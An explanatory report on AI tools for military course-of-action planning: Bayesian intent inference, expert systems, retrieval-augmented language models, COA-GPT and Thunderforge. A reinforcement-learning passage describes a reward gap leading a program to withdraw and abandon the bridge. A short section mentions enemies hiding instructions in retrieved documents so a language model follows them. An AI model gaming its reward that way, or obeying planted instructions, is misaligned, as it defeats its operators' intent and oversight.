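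Questions are more direct but take more attention. If each of the three doubts about the bridge has two possible answers, there are eight readings of the order. A program can draft a plan for each reading and ask only where the plans differ. If the battalion would keep its shells away from the bridge whether trucks or tanks had to cross, the program can ask about weight later. It needs to ask immediately whether to prepare the bridge for demolition, because the engineers need hours to place the charges.

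If the enemy is jamming the radio or the brigade commander is asleep, the program may get no answer. It can then state its assumption and favor a plan that works under several readings. Assuming that tanks must be able to cross is safe, since a bridge that carries tanks will also carry trucks, though the extra protection may take more men or ammunition. No assumption about demolition is as safe. The brigade commander may not have thought about demolition either, in which case the question prompts the commander to form an intention rather than reveal one.

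### Inferring an adversary's plan

None of these safeguards are available with an enemy, who will not answer questions truthfully, but planners still want an estimate of the enemy's intent. For an Army project described in *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming*, Dominguez, McDermott and Brown (2020) interviewed six wargaming experts, all instructors at Army leadership schools. One mentioned the challenge of visualising several enemy courses of action. The project's slides give the example of a division planner who might ask how likely an enemy course of action is, to decide how much time to spend planning for it.

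Bayesian plan recognition calculates that likelihood. It starts with a list of plans the enemy may be following and a prior probability for each, meaning its probability before the new observation. For each plan, someone estimates how probable the observation would be if the enemy were following it. The program multiplies each prior by the matching estimate, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives each plan's posterior probability.

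At the river, the staff thinks the enemy has a 0.3 probability of attacking and 0.7 of withdrawing. A drone then sees bridging equipment moving forward. An attacker would probably want it in case the battalion destroys the bridge, so the staff estimates a 0.8 probability of this sighting if the enemy is going to attack. A withdrawing force might move such equipment to get its own vehicles over a stream, but less often, so the staff estimates a 0.2 probability of the sighting if the enemy is going to withdraw.

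| | Attack | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood of the sighting | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Posterior probability | 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63 | 0.14 ÷ 0.38 = 0.37 |

One sighting has made attack the more likely plan. But the enemy could be staging a feint, moving the equipment to pin the battalion down while the rest of the enemy force leaves. If this possibility raises the likelihood of the sighting under withdrawal to 0.6, the product in the right-hand column becomes 0.42. The posterior probability of attack is then 0.24 ÷ 0.66, or 0.36, so withdrawal is now the more likely plan even though the drone's sighting is the same.

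The staff should ask what a figure of 0.6 assumes. If an enemy moves bridging equipment with probability 0.8 when attacking or feinting, and at the old rate of 0.2 when withdrawing without a feint, then 0.6 implies that two in three withdrawals include a feint, which is a strong claim about the enemy. The claim is easier to examine if the staff split the withdrawal into two plans. After the sighting, a withdrawal with a feint then has a probability of 0.57, a real attack 0.36 and a plain withdrawal 0.07. An officer who finds 0.57 absurd can object to the assumed frequency of feints instead of arguing about the result.

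The best response to a possible feint is usually to look for evidence that the enemy could fake only by giving up something valuable. Suppose the drone also finds large stocks of artillery ammunition near the front, which has a likelihood of 0.7 if the enemy plans to attack and 0.1 if it plans to withdraw, whether or not it is feinting. If the two sightings are independent given the enemy's plan, the probability of attack rises from 0.36 to 0.80. The enemy could fake this too, but it would have to be willing to leave the ammunition behind.

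A commander must also weigh a probability against what is at stake. If being caught unprepared by an attack is four times as bad as preparing for one that never comes, the battalion should prepare whenever the probability of attack exceeds 0.2. Both 0.63 and 0.36 are well above that, so the feint changes the estimate but not this decision. The planner in the example from Dominguez and colleagues would be wrong to divide planning time according to likelihood alone. Partly for this reason, army staffs traditionally plan against the enemy's most dangerous course of action as well as the most likely one.

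The arithmetic is easy, but few armies have observed enough attacks and withdrawals by the same enemy to count how often bridging equipment moved first, so specialists estimate most of the likelihoods. Larger systems connect plans to the tasks they require, and tasks to the signs they leave, which lets specialists make many small estimates instead of a few large ones. Like the two-column table, these systems assign a probability of zero to any plan that nobody listed, however much evidence there is for it.

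Neural networks learn the connection between signs and plans from examples, so nobody has to estimate each likelihood. Much of the published work concerns aircraft, and many of the papers come from Chinese military universities, including the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. A typical network receives a series of measurements of one aircraft, such as its speed, height, heading, distance and whether its radar is on. A recurrent network processes these in order and keeps a numerical summary of the earlier ones, because a descent after a sharp turn may mean something different from a descent alone. It then gives a probability for each of several labels, such as attack, reconnaissance, feint or withdrawal. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the correct labels on thousands of example flights.

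Researchers often report accuracy above 90 percent, but usually on simulated flights that specialists have labelled. The figure therefore measures how well the network has learned the behaviour the simulation's designers built in. If the simulated aircraft making feints turn back sooner or leave their radars off, the network will learn to spot feints by those signs. But a real pilot making a feint will try to fly exactly like an attacker for as long as possible.

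A network can also give too many false warnings if attacks are more common in its training examples than in reality. Suppose it has trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless patrols and gets 95 percent of each right. If only one flight in fifty near the river is an attack, then out of a thousand flights it will correctly flag 19 of the 20 attacks and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 patrols, so only 28 percent of its warnings will be genuine. The staff can correct for this by rescaling the network's output to the true proportion of attacks. They may know that proportion after months of watching the same airspace, but they will not know it on the first day of a war.

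## How is expert knowledge put into the machine?

Once software has identified what a commander wants, it also needs information about how soldiers can achieve it. In the river example, this includes how wide a gap a bridging vehicle can span, how long a minefield takes to lay and how many attackers it usually takes to beat a dug-in company. An expert knowledge base stores this information as rules, facts and cases taken from specialists or doctrine. In older systems, people wrote each rule in a formal language. Newer systems keep the manuals in ordinary English and use a language model to look up information in them.

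### The classical design

An expert system is a program that reasons from a store of rules. Zhang's *Application of Intelligent Technology in Operation Command Assistant Decision System*, a paper from the Dalian Naval Academy in China, describes the usual design. A database holds facts that change, such as where units are and how much fuel they have. A model base holds mathematical models, such as one that calculates travel times. A knowledge base holds the specialists' rules, and an inference engine combines these rules with the facts to reach conclusions. Because the engine is separate from the rules, a specialist can change a rule without rewriting the program.

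Kingston (2001), in *High Performance Knowledge Bases*, gives an actual rule about a light bridge that an armoured vehicle carries and lays across a gap. In plain English, the vehicle can bridge the gap if the gap is shorter than 17.37 metres, the banks slope by no more than 13.5 degrees and the vehicle is at the site.

Suppose that shellfire destroys the river bridge at 1100 and leaves a gap of 15 metres between banks that slope at 9 degrees. The nearest bridging vehicle is 10 kilometres to the rear. The engine starts from the goal and works backwards, a method known as backward chaining:

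1. The goal is a usable crossing. The engine finds the bridging rule, whose conclusion matches that goal.
2. It looks up the gap and the slope in the database. Both are within the limits.
3. The vehicle is not at the site, so the third condition fails. The engine makes this condition a new goal and finds another rule: a vehicle can reach a site if it has fuel and an open road. The database confirms both.
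4. A model calculates the time. Ten kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour takes 30 minutes, and laying the bridge takes, say, another ten.
5. Every condition can now be met, so the bridging rule fires. The engine proposes moving the vehicle and opening the crossing at about 1140.

The engine records every rule and fact it uses, so it can print them under its advice. An engineer who has just measured the gap at 18 metres can see which entry is wrong. Omissions are harder to spot. This rule doesn't test the weight of the vehicles that will cross, and if no other rule does, the printout will look complete even though the brigade's tanks may be too heavy for the bridge.

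### Building knowledge bases quickly

Kingston's rule comes from High Performance Knowledge Bases, a DARPA programme that ran from 1997 to 1999. The programme tested the claim that teams could build large knowledge bases quickly, partly by reusing each other's ontologies. An ontology defines the concepts in a subject and how they relate, for example that a tank company is a kind of military unit. Cohen, Schrag and colleagues (1998) conceded in *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* that assembling knowledge bases from a library of reusable parts was "not immediately achievable" and needed more basic research.

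One problem in the first year was planning how to get a military convoy past a blown bridge, a minefield or another obstacle. Four teams received the same data and notes from interviews with experts, but they added knowledge in different ways. Kingston's team at Edinburgh turned published documents into rules by hand. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts, helped write a translator that generated several thousand axioms (single formal statements, such as the width of a river) in a few weeks. A team at the University of Southern California used software that detected missing information, such as a bridge with no length. At George Mason University, a former soldier on the staff taught the university's program, Disciple, by working through examples.

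In the June 1998 test, Kingston's program could deal only with bridging gaps and answered two of ten questions. After corrections, those two answers scored 100 percent. The evaluators sensibly measured coverage separately from accuracy, because accuracy alone would have made a program that left eight questions unanswered look perfect. Kingston considers the California and George Mason programs joint winners. The George Mason team added 100 rules during the two weeks of testing, which doubled its total.

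Kingston's team had hoped that Cyc's common-sense knowledge would help with changes in the real world, such as a river freezing hard enough to make crossing easier. Few such changes came up. The organisers did introduce a new subject, craters in roads, but they supplied the definitions and gave the teams a week to add them. The results are therefore good evidence of how fast people can enter knowledge they know they need, but much weaker evidence of how the programs would have handled a surprise.

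### Disciple-COA

In the second year the teams built programs to criticise courses of action. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) explains how a critiquing system differs from an ordinary expert system. The user proposes a decision first, and the program then looks for risks, improvements and alternatives. The officer thus keeps the initiative, and the program can be useful even if it covers only part of the subject.

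George Mason's entry, Disciple-COA, took a plan as a sketch and a description in restricted English, and assessed it against the nine principles of war and five "tenets of army operations" in the US Army's 1993 operations manual. *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base for Course of Action*, by Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, gives an example for the principle of mass, which means concentrating force where it will decide the battle. The program credited a plan with a major strength because its main attack had a force ratio of 10.6 at the decisive point, against a recommended 3.0. It printed the relevant passage from the manual beside this judgement. The user could also ask for a justification at three levels of detail, from the general line of reasoning to every piece of knowledge used.

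An officer taught the program by working through a real assessment as a series of questions. The first was whether an enemy reconnaissance unit was present, and the answer was that one was present and was screening. The next was whether the plan destroyed that unit. It did, so the plan was strong on security. For each answer, the program proposed formal reasons, such as that the unit belonged to the enemy and that screening is a form of intelligence collection, and the officer picked the right ones.

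Disciple then turned the example into a rule with two sets of conditions. The narrow set covered only that unit and that screen, while the broad set covered any deployable enemy unit with any intelligence-collection task. If a new case met only the broad conditions, the program treated its conclusion as only plausible. It used the officer's verdict on each new case to widen the narrow set or tighten the broad one.

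Alphatech, a contractor, ran the final evaluation in July 1999. Military experts marked the answers, giving 50 percent of the credit for correctness, 30 for the justification, 10 for being intelligible to a lay reader and 10 for citing sources. A program could earn another 10 for suggesting improvements. Disciple-COA scored 115 percent for recall, while the other three programs scored between 57 and 70. Recall could exceed 100 percent because the markers credited good answers that were missing from their list, but divided the total by the length of that list. Precision, which divides by the number of answers a program gave, was 82 percent for Disciple-COA and between 57 and 76 for the others.

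These marks show that experts mostly agreed with the program's comments and reasons. The evaluation didn't test the plans against an enemy, so it isn't evidence that a plan with better marks would do better in battle.

The knowledge base grew by 46 percent during the ten days of the evaluation, to the equivalent of 9,092 axioms, but the developers were still doing much of that work. In August 1999 they tried Disciple with four officers at Fort Leavenworth who had no experience of building knowledge bases. After about 16 hours of training, each officer entered 26 rules in roughly three hours with little help. However, the officers did not have to build the ontology or model the reasoning, two of the slowest parts of the job, because the developers had provided both. Disciple was still a research prototype when AFCEA reported on it, and Michael Bowman, an Army officer on the team, said that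 a version for the field would need to be rewritten in another programming language.

### Why the work is slow and the rules break

Specialists call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Part of it is vocabulary. Cycorp's team had to create terms as specific as the unladen weight of one type of recovery vehicle before its translator could import the facts. According to Kingston, this took so much effort that the team's planner couldn't handle every aspect of the problem. Officers can't be expected to learn hundreds of formal names, so with Disciple they had to recognise a correct explanation, not write one.

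Experts also leave things out. Like Klein's fire commanders, they may not notice the judgements they make. An officer may give a rule of thumb and remember its exceptions only when a case goes wrong.

*A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Course of Action Analysis* (Barker, Blythe and colleagues, 2003) describes SHAKEN, a system that let experts enter knowledge by joining boxes in a diagram. Its built-in rule required an attacker to have three times the enemy's combat power. When a plan sent an aviation battalion against an armoured unit, the program warned that the attackers were too weak. But helicopters can attack tanks effectively with half the tanks' combat power, so an expert added a special case with a ratio of 0.5, and the warning disappeared.

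That correction was easy because an expert was at the screen. Barker and colleagues expected specialists to enter this kind of knowledge in an Army laboratory, long before anyone used the system in the field. A commander who encountered a new exception in battle would have had to notice the bad advice and ignore it. Entering the plan took one to two hours, but the experts wanted it to take 15 minutes.

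Rule writers can't foresee every exception. Ten true-or-false conditions can combine in 1,024 ways. Rule writers avoid listing every combination by leaving out conditions that don't matter, but a new weapon can make an omitted condition important. For example, a rule that rewards a commander for massing tanks near the decisive point might not have needed a condition about small drones in 1999, but it would need one now.

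A different kind of war may require new concepts as well as new rules. In *Course of Action Ontology for Counterinsurgency Operations*, Darr, Benjamin and Mayer (2010) built a separate ontology for campaigns against insurgents, with its own measures for describing a plan's objectives. Conventional measures, such as the ratio of one side's tanks to the other's, are not much use for judging whether villagers will report a roadside bomb.

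### Putting documents into a language model's prompt

A language model already has much military knowledge from its training text, but some of it is wrong or out of date, and the model has no access to classified weapons data. To add knowledge, developers can train the model further or put the information in its prompt, the text it receives with each request. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes MilChat, an offline assistant for questions about enemy equipment. Its developers trained an open Chinese model on military data, adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. COA-GPT, the US Army's experimental planner, receives doctrine and specialist knowledge in its prompt.

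A whole library of manuals won't fit in a prompt, so many systems search for the relevant parts first, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A program cuts the manuals into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, or vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and copies them into the prompt.

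In a simplified example with two-number vectors, the question "What gap can our bridging vehicle span?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a passage on bridging vehicles becomes (0.6, 0.8) and one on field kitchens becomes (0.8, −0.6). To compare the question with each passage, the program multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the products. The bridging passage scores 0.96 and the kitchen passage 0.28, so the program retrieves the bridging passage. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more.

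*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes this kind of search as mature for text and as a way to reduce invented answers. But air staffs also rely on target photographs, diagrams and maps, which require a search that can match pictures with words.

Similarity is a crude guide to relevance. "Lay the bridge before the tanks arrive" and "Do not lay the bridge before the tanks arrive" are likely to have very similar vectors. A question may also need facts from several documents. To find out which unit can bring a bridging vehicle to the river by 1500, the staff needs the equipment list, the road report and the latest unit positions.

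A knowledge graph can connect those parts. It stores facts as links between named things, for example "engineer platoon – has – bridging vehicle" and "bridging vehicle – can span – 17 metres". A program can follow the links from the river to the roads that reach it, then to the units on those roads and their equipment. The facts it finds go into the model's prompt. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation* describes another system, which uses a graph as a framework within which a language model writes simulation scenarios.

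The store can also hold past plans. *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Chinese researchers, cites work that uses a military knowledge graph to match a new situation with existing contingency plans. A plan made for another river may remind the staff to guard the far bank, but it may also contain an assumption that was true only at that river.

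Developers still have to test how well a model knows its subject. *SALUTE* (2026), a benchmark for defence models, uses a language model to turn passages of doctrine into questions, such as what a unit is for or how a decision depends on conditions. The generator must reject passages that are too fragmentary. The questions must make sense without the original passage, so they test what a model learned in training. A headquarters that relies on retrieval also needs to test whether the search finds the right passage and whether the model follows that passage over conflicting information from its training.

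### Rules and retrieval compared

| | Hand-written rules | Language model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only the subjects that specialists have entered | Almost any subject, with uneven reliability |
| Upkeep | Specialists revise rules and check how they interact | Staff replace documents and remove old copies |
| Traceability | A record of the rules and facts that produced the answer | Passages supplied to the model, which may not have followed them |
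| Typical error | No answer, or a rule applied to a case its author didn't foresee | A fluent answer from the wrong passage, or from no passage at all |

Jiao and colleagues reach a similar judgement about rules and learned models in general. In their view, rule-based reasoning runs efficiently and can cope with uncertainty, but writing the rules takes a great deal of labour and specialist knowledge. They consider learned models less dependent on people's assumptions but say they need large, complete sets of training data. The claim about assumptions is doubtful for language models, which learn from human-written text and so absorb many of the writers' assumptions.

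Learned models can fail in unfamiliar situations too. Zhang, who wrote about neural networks before most current systems existed, gives this as an important reason such decision aids were not yet ready for warships.

Small errors in retrieval add up over a plan. If a search finds the right passage 90 percent of the time and the model then uses it correctly 95 percent of the time, one lookup succeeds in about 86 percent of cases. If a plan depends on ten independent lookups, all ten succeed only about 21 percent of the time. Rules don't make random errors of this kind, but a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time.

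The two methods work better together for some jobs. A language model can find the bridging vehicle's limit in a manual, and an ordinary rule can compare it with the measured gap. The staff then has to check only one number and its source, without trusting the model's arithmetic. Someone still has to prepare the documents, as one vendor did when it cleaned its briefing data before a trial.

### Whose expertise, and from when?

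Only a few people usually supply the knowledge in a knowledge base. Disciple's bridging rules came largely from one former soldier, and a retired American lieutenant general helped to develop SHAKEN. A colonel who has spent a career in tanks may set different limits from one who has served in light infantry. In the 1998 test, Disciple produced a few correct solutions that the expert hadn't considered. A marking scheme that accepted only the expert's answers would have counted them as mistakes.

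When experts disagree, averaging their answers can produce a rule that none of them believes. If one officer wants three attackers for each defender and another wants six in a town, a limit of 4.5 is too strict for open country and too lax for the town. It makes more sense to ask what situation each officer had in mind, which here would show that the limit depends on terrain. If they still disagree, the program can store both limits under the officers' names and alert the commander when the choice between them changes its recommendation.

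Doctrine also goes out of date. Disciple-COA judged plans by the US Army's 1993 tenets: initiative, agility, depth, synchronisation and versatility. The Army's 2022 operations manual lists agility, convergence, endurance and depth. Updating a rule base would mean writing rules for the new tenets and finding every old rule that depended on the dropped ones. With retrieval, the staff can load the new manual in minutes, but a search may return the old one because the two share much of their wording. A date filter can help keep the old manual out of the results, but it can't remove the old doctrine that a model learned in training.

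An official manual may be out of date. Units at the front can learn in weeks that a drone makes a textbook position untenable, while a new edition of the manual may take years. A system could also retrieve recent reports from those units, but then someone has to decide whether one battalion's report outweighs the manual. A language model that receives both may simply blend them.

### What an enemy could do with the rules

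An enemy that knows a rule can arrange the facts to trigger it. Suppose nine companies are ready to attack three, which just meets the required ratio of three to one. One convincing dummy company would reduce the apparent ratio to 2.25, and the program would advise against an attack that should succeed. The enemy could also use the bridging rule, by blowing a gap of 18 metres where 15 would have been easier. But that limit comes from the vehicle, and the enemy could learn it from the manufacturer's brochure. An enemy gains most from knowing rules that express a habit or a preference, because it can then change the advice without changing what the force can do.

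An enemy could also exploit retrieval by planting a false report where it expects the other side to collect it, or by hiding instructions in a document in the hope that the language model will follow them. Storing past plans is risky too, because anyone who stole them would learn how the army usually defends a river. Zhang warns more generally that hackers could alter a decision-support program and so distort its advice.

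Keeping the rules secret helps only partly, because the US Army publishes many of its manuals and an opponent can learn habits by watching.

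## How does software draft and rank courses of action?

Once software has a usable record of the commander's intent and some military knowledge, it can draft and rank plans in four steps. It generates candidate plans, simulates each one to estimate what would happen, scores the results and presents some of the plans to the commander. Some products skip steps. For example, a chatbot may write three plans and recommend one without simulating any of them.

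### Three ways to generate plans

Search and optimisation methods treat a plan as a set of choices. Suppose the battalion at the river can put each of its three companies in any of eight positions, at any of three start times. Each company then has 24 options, and the three together have 13,824 combinations. If the engineers can do one of four tasks and the artillery can give priority to one of five areas, there are 276,480 plans. A program that takes a thousandth of a second per plan can check all of them for basic feasibility in under five minutes. If each plan needs a simulation that takes a minute to run, a single computer would take 192 days.

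Search programs therefore apply quick tests first. If a company can't reach a position before the enemy does, the program can discard every plan that sends it there. It may then take one of the remaining plans, change one choice at a time and keep each change that improves the score. This is fast, but the search can stop at a plan that no single change improves, even though a better plan exists. Moving one company to a ridge may make the plan worse, because the company would be alone there, while moving two might make it much better. Starting the search from many different plans reduces this problem.

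A plan's score also depends on what the enemy does. Suppose that putting all three companies on the eastern road scores 9 if the attack comes from the east and 2 if it comes from the north, while splitting them scores 6 and 5. A program that assumes an eastern attack will rank the first plan higher, but one that ranks plans by their worst score, a common rule in game theory, will choose the second. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) is an attempt to apply game theory to this kind of planning. Under either rule, the program can only combine choices that somebody has listed, so it will not suggest asking the neighbouring battalion for a company unless that option is on the list.

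In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives points for good results and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the actions that succeeded. Its designers decide what earns points instead of explaining how to fight, and any gap in their scoring rules can lead to strange behaviour. If the program earns points when the bridge is still standing at 1800, whoever holds it, the program may learn to withdraw at once and leave the enemy an undamaged bridge. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study of automated planning, adds that such programs depend heavily on the environment they trained in. They may do badly with a new vehicle, a changed weapon range or different starting positions.

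A large language model can draft a plan from a written description, without a list of choices or training battles for each new map. The plan may well include asking the neighbouring battalion for help. These models typically fail by producing a plan that reads well but cannot work. Huang and colleagues list conflicting actions, use of more resources than the force has, and physically impossible movements. For example, a plan might order a company to defend the bridge and patrol the eastern road at the same hour, in two paragraphs that each make sense on their own.

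### COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published the prompt behind the US Army's experimental planner and a test of its plans. They used GPT-4 Turbo and a related model that accepts images. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still a good example of how to connect a language model to a simulator.

The fixed part of the prompt gives the model the role of a commander's assistant and lists the two commands it may use. One moves a unit to a point on the map and has it fight any enemy on the way, and the other has it attack a particular enemy unit. This part also names six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks from doctrine. The rest of the prompt describes the mission: the objective, the river and its bridges, and the type and coordinates of every unit on both sides. In some tests the model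 also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

The model returns each plan in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other programs can read. Each plan has a name, an overview and one command for every friendly unit. The overview must explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, four of the Army's five tests for a course of action. Giving every unit a command covers the fifth, completeness, at least in a narrow sense, and an ordinary program can easily check that no unit is missing. The overview is only the model's own justification, so it may confidently describe an infeasible plan as feasible.

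Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units, mostly armour, had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Every unit followed its single command until the battle ended. The game gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and took away 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating across a bridge.

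Commanders are supposed to improve a draft by commenting on it. In the test, every draft received the same two comments to keep the comparison fair. One was to have both aviation units attack the enemy aviation unit. The other was to send only the scout to one bridge and split most of the other units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. The model followed both instructions. Scores rose and became more consistent, but this doesn't show how well the tool responds to an ordinary commander's remarks, because the comments were specific tactical advice and part of the improvement may have come from the quality of that advice.

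The comparison programs learned the same scenario by reinforcement learning. The best of them used one human demonstration to build its own series of training exercises and needed 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT produced a plan within seconds, and with text input alone it had a higher average score than all of these programs before it received any comments. With the satellite image added, its first drafts scored about the same as the comparison programs, but its plans scored higher than theirs after the comments. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent less than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

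Despite that small gap, losses differed. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other programs, while the human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more because it gave each unit one command at the start, whereas the human and the other programs could change their commands throughout the battle. This explanation is reasonable, and it makes the high scores more impressive, since COA-GPT earned them without adjusting its plan. But COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemy units as the older programs and lost more of its own, so its extra points must have come mostly from getting units across the bridges. Under these rules, the points for crossing a bridge cancel the penalty if the unit is then destroyed, though a commander would probably still count that unit as a loss.

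The comparison also rests on about five independent plans per version of the tool, all for one mission on one map, although each version was tested in 50 battles. The researchers ran each of a version's five plans ten times, but they note that the game is mostly deterministic, so repeated runs of the same plan give similar results.

The simulated enemy was also weak. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the main crossings and fired when an attacker came within range, and its aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. The model also had the position of every enemy unit, which the battalion at the river doesn't have. The researchers adjusted the game's units to imitate military ones in range, damage, speed and health, but they mention no fuel shortages, jammed radios or civilians on the bridges. Goecks and Waytowich want future simulators to include enemy commanders with their own intentions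 and strategies.

For deception to work, the simulation would need more capable opponents on both sides. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director’s Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simple war game built at the US Army's research laboratory. Friendly soldiers fire missiles through a gap on the left so that the enemy expects an attack there, and then the tanks go through a gap on the right. Those missiles would be wasted against COA-GPT's scripted enemy, so a planner that learns from such a simulator has no reason to propose a feint.

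### Simulating against an enemy that reacts

Huang and colleagues built a system that is meant to avoid both impossible plans and a passive simulated enemy. It divides the drafting among several language-model agents, each with its own instructions. One explores routes, one assesses the situation and one coordinates the units. A checker then tests the plan against hard limits, such as weapon range and ammunition, and sends faulty parts back for redrafting. The system then runs the plan in a combat simulator against an opponent that predicts where the plan's most important units will go and moves its defences and fire to meet them.

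In the simulator, this system improved mission success by 19.4 percent and cut operational cost by 41.7 percent compared with a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. The reacting opponent was 31.8 percent better at suppressing the attackers than a traditional rule-based one. These figures are good evidence that checking drafts and testing them against a harder enemy helps. They don't show whether the winning plans would work outside that simulator, because the same team chose the opponent and the measures of success.

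A program can also run the simulation while it is still drafting. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes a program that proposes an action, predicts its consequences with a learned model of the game and revises the action before carrying it out. At the river, such a program might propose sending the reserve company forward, predict that this would leave the northern approach empty at 1000 and keep the company back instead. It would need a good model of the enemy, since a wrong prediction can lead it to replace a good proposal with a bad one.

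Running more simulations makes the estimate of a plan's chance of success more precise, but not necessarily more accurate. If a plan succeeds in eight runs out of ten, the standard error of that 80 percent is about 13 percentage points, so a rival plan with seven successes may be just as good. With a thousand runs, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points. But if all thousand runs assume that the enemy comes by the eastern road, the estimate will be wrong if the attack comes from the north, despite its small standard error.

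### A proposed system for the whole planning process

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, set out how these parts might fit into a headquarters. The three work in South Korea, at the defence ministry, a university and the state defence research agency. Their design follows the army's planning steps in order:

1. A language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts the assigned tasks, the purpose and the tasks that the order implies.
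2. Other programs combine maps, weather, enemy doctrine and new sightings into a picture of the enemy, including the probable positions of units that nobody has seen.
3. An AI model generates several courses of action from the mission, the terrain, the enemy's positions and the available forces.
4. A simulator plays each one against the enemy's most likely course of action.
5. The system compares them by probability of success, expected damage and the reliability of each plan, then recommends one and explains why.

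Park and colleagues did not build or test this system. Digital maps with terrain layers already exist, and armies run rule-based simulations, but the rest is a proposal that they leave for later work to validate. They write that the architecture "demonstrates the feasibility" of AI-assisted planning, which is too strong for a design on paper. They also claim that current AI can generate all possible courses of action, given the right data, which is doubtful. Even the small river example has 276,480 courses of action, and that number depends entirely on which choices someone thought to include.

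The second step needs particular care. If enemy doctrine suggests that artillery will be behind a hill, the software marks a battery there with a dashed line. Observed units have solid lines, so an officer can tell a guess from a sighting. If the simulator receives only a list of coordinates, it will treat both as facts, and every plan will have to deal with a battery that may not exist. It is also risky to test only against the most likely enemy plan, because a course of action that does well there may fail against the most dangerous one.

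The design keeps the steps separate, so a staff officer can inspect the extracted tasks before any plan depends on them. Park and colleagues say that mission analysis needs more precision than any other stage. They want AI to support the commander's decision, not replace it. The commander still makes the final choice, but only after the system has interpreted the order, guessed at enemy forces it couldn't see and discarded most of the alternatives.

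### Thunderforge

The United States is testing similar ideas at a much higher level than a battalion. On 5 March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, announced a prototype contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system combines Scale AI's software agents with Anduril's Lattice platform and Microsoft's language models. Its first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which each run US operations across a whole region. Defense One (2025) reports that the tool is for developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and making strategic assessments. The announcement, as MeriTalk quotes it, describes agents that simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action.

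Bob Stephenson, an official at Indo-Pacific Command, said the staff had run one exercise with AI tools and was about to use its Thunderforge work in another. The second is part of the annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the website of the contractor, Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026) complain that US operational plans take two years to write. They describe a larger aim, which is to build agents that "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight.

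By October 2026 the prototype was in use at both commands, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a short summary of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook. It reports that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a task that used to take specialists weeks. It also says that in independent testing, planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as the control groups', but it identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization". Scale AI's product page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, repeats the 36 percent figure without a supporting study.

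The 36 percent figure, even if it is right, covers only mission analysis, the second of the seven planning steps. Scale AI's advertisement for the eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies it to planning as a whole. If mission analysis took a quarter of the planning time, cutting it by 36 percent would shorten the whole process by 9 percent. No official test result or decision to make the prototype a permanent system seems to be public. The Pentagon also has a broader project, Agent Network, which its AI website, AI.mil, describes as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but it is unclear how Thunderforge relates to it.

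### How weights decide the winner

Most scoring methods turn a simulator's results into a score for each criterion, multiply each score by a weight and add up the products. The weights express how much each criterion matters and usually add up to 1. Misreading the commander's intent can lead to the wrong weights and so change the recommendation.

Suppose the software offers two plans for the river. In plan A, the companies take up positions around the bridge, which is quick but brings the fighting close to it. In plan B, they move to a ridge farther east, which takes longer but keeps most of the shells away from the bridge. The table gives each plan's scores out of 10 and its totals under two sets of weights.

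| | Speed | Low losses | Intact bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for plan A | 9 | 4 | 3 | |
| Marks for plan B | 5 | 7 | 9 | |
| First set of weights | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A 6.8, B 6.2 |
| Second set of weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | A 5.6, B 7.0 |

If the software treats the order mainly as a demand for speed, it uses the first set of weights and recommends plan A. If it gives "keep the bridge usable" as much weight as speed, it recommends plan B. The calculations are correct in both cases, so no warning appears. A commander who sees only "plan A, 6.8" has no sign that the software gave the bridge too little weight.

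The staff can test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. With the weight for losses fixed at 0.2, plan A ranks first only while the weight for the bridge stays below 0.26. The software could display "Plan A is best unless the bridge matters slightly more than assumed." That would help a commander more than a second decimal place, because few people know whether they value a bridge at 0.2 or 0.3, but most can say whether it matters as much as speed.

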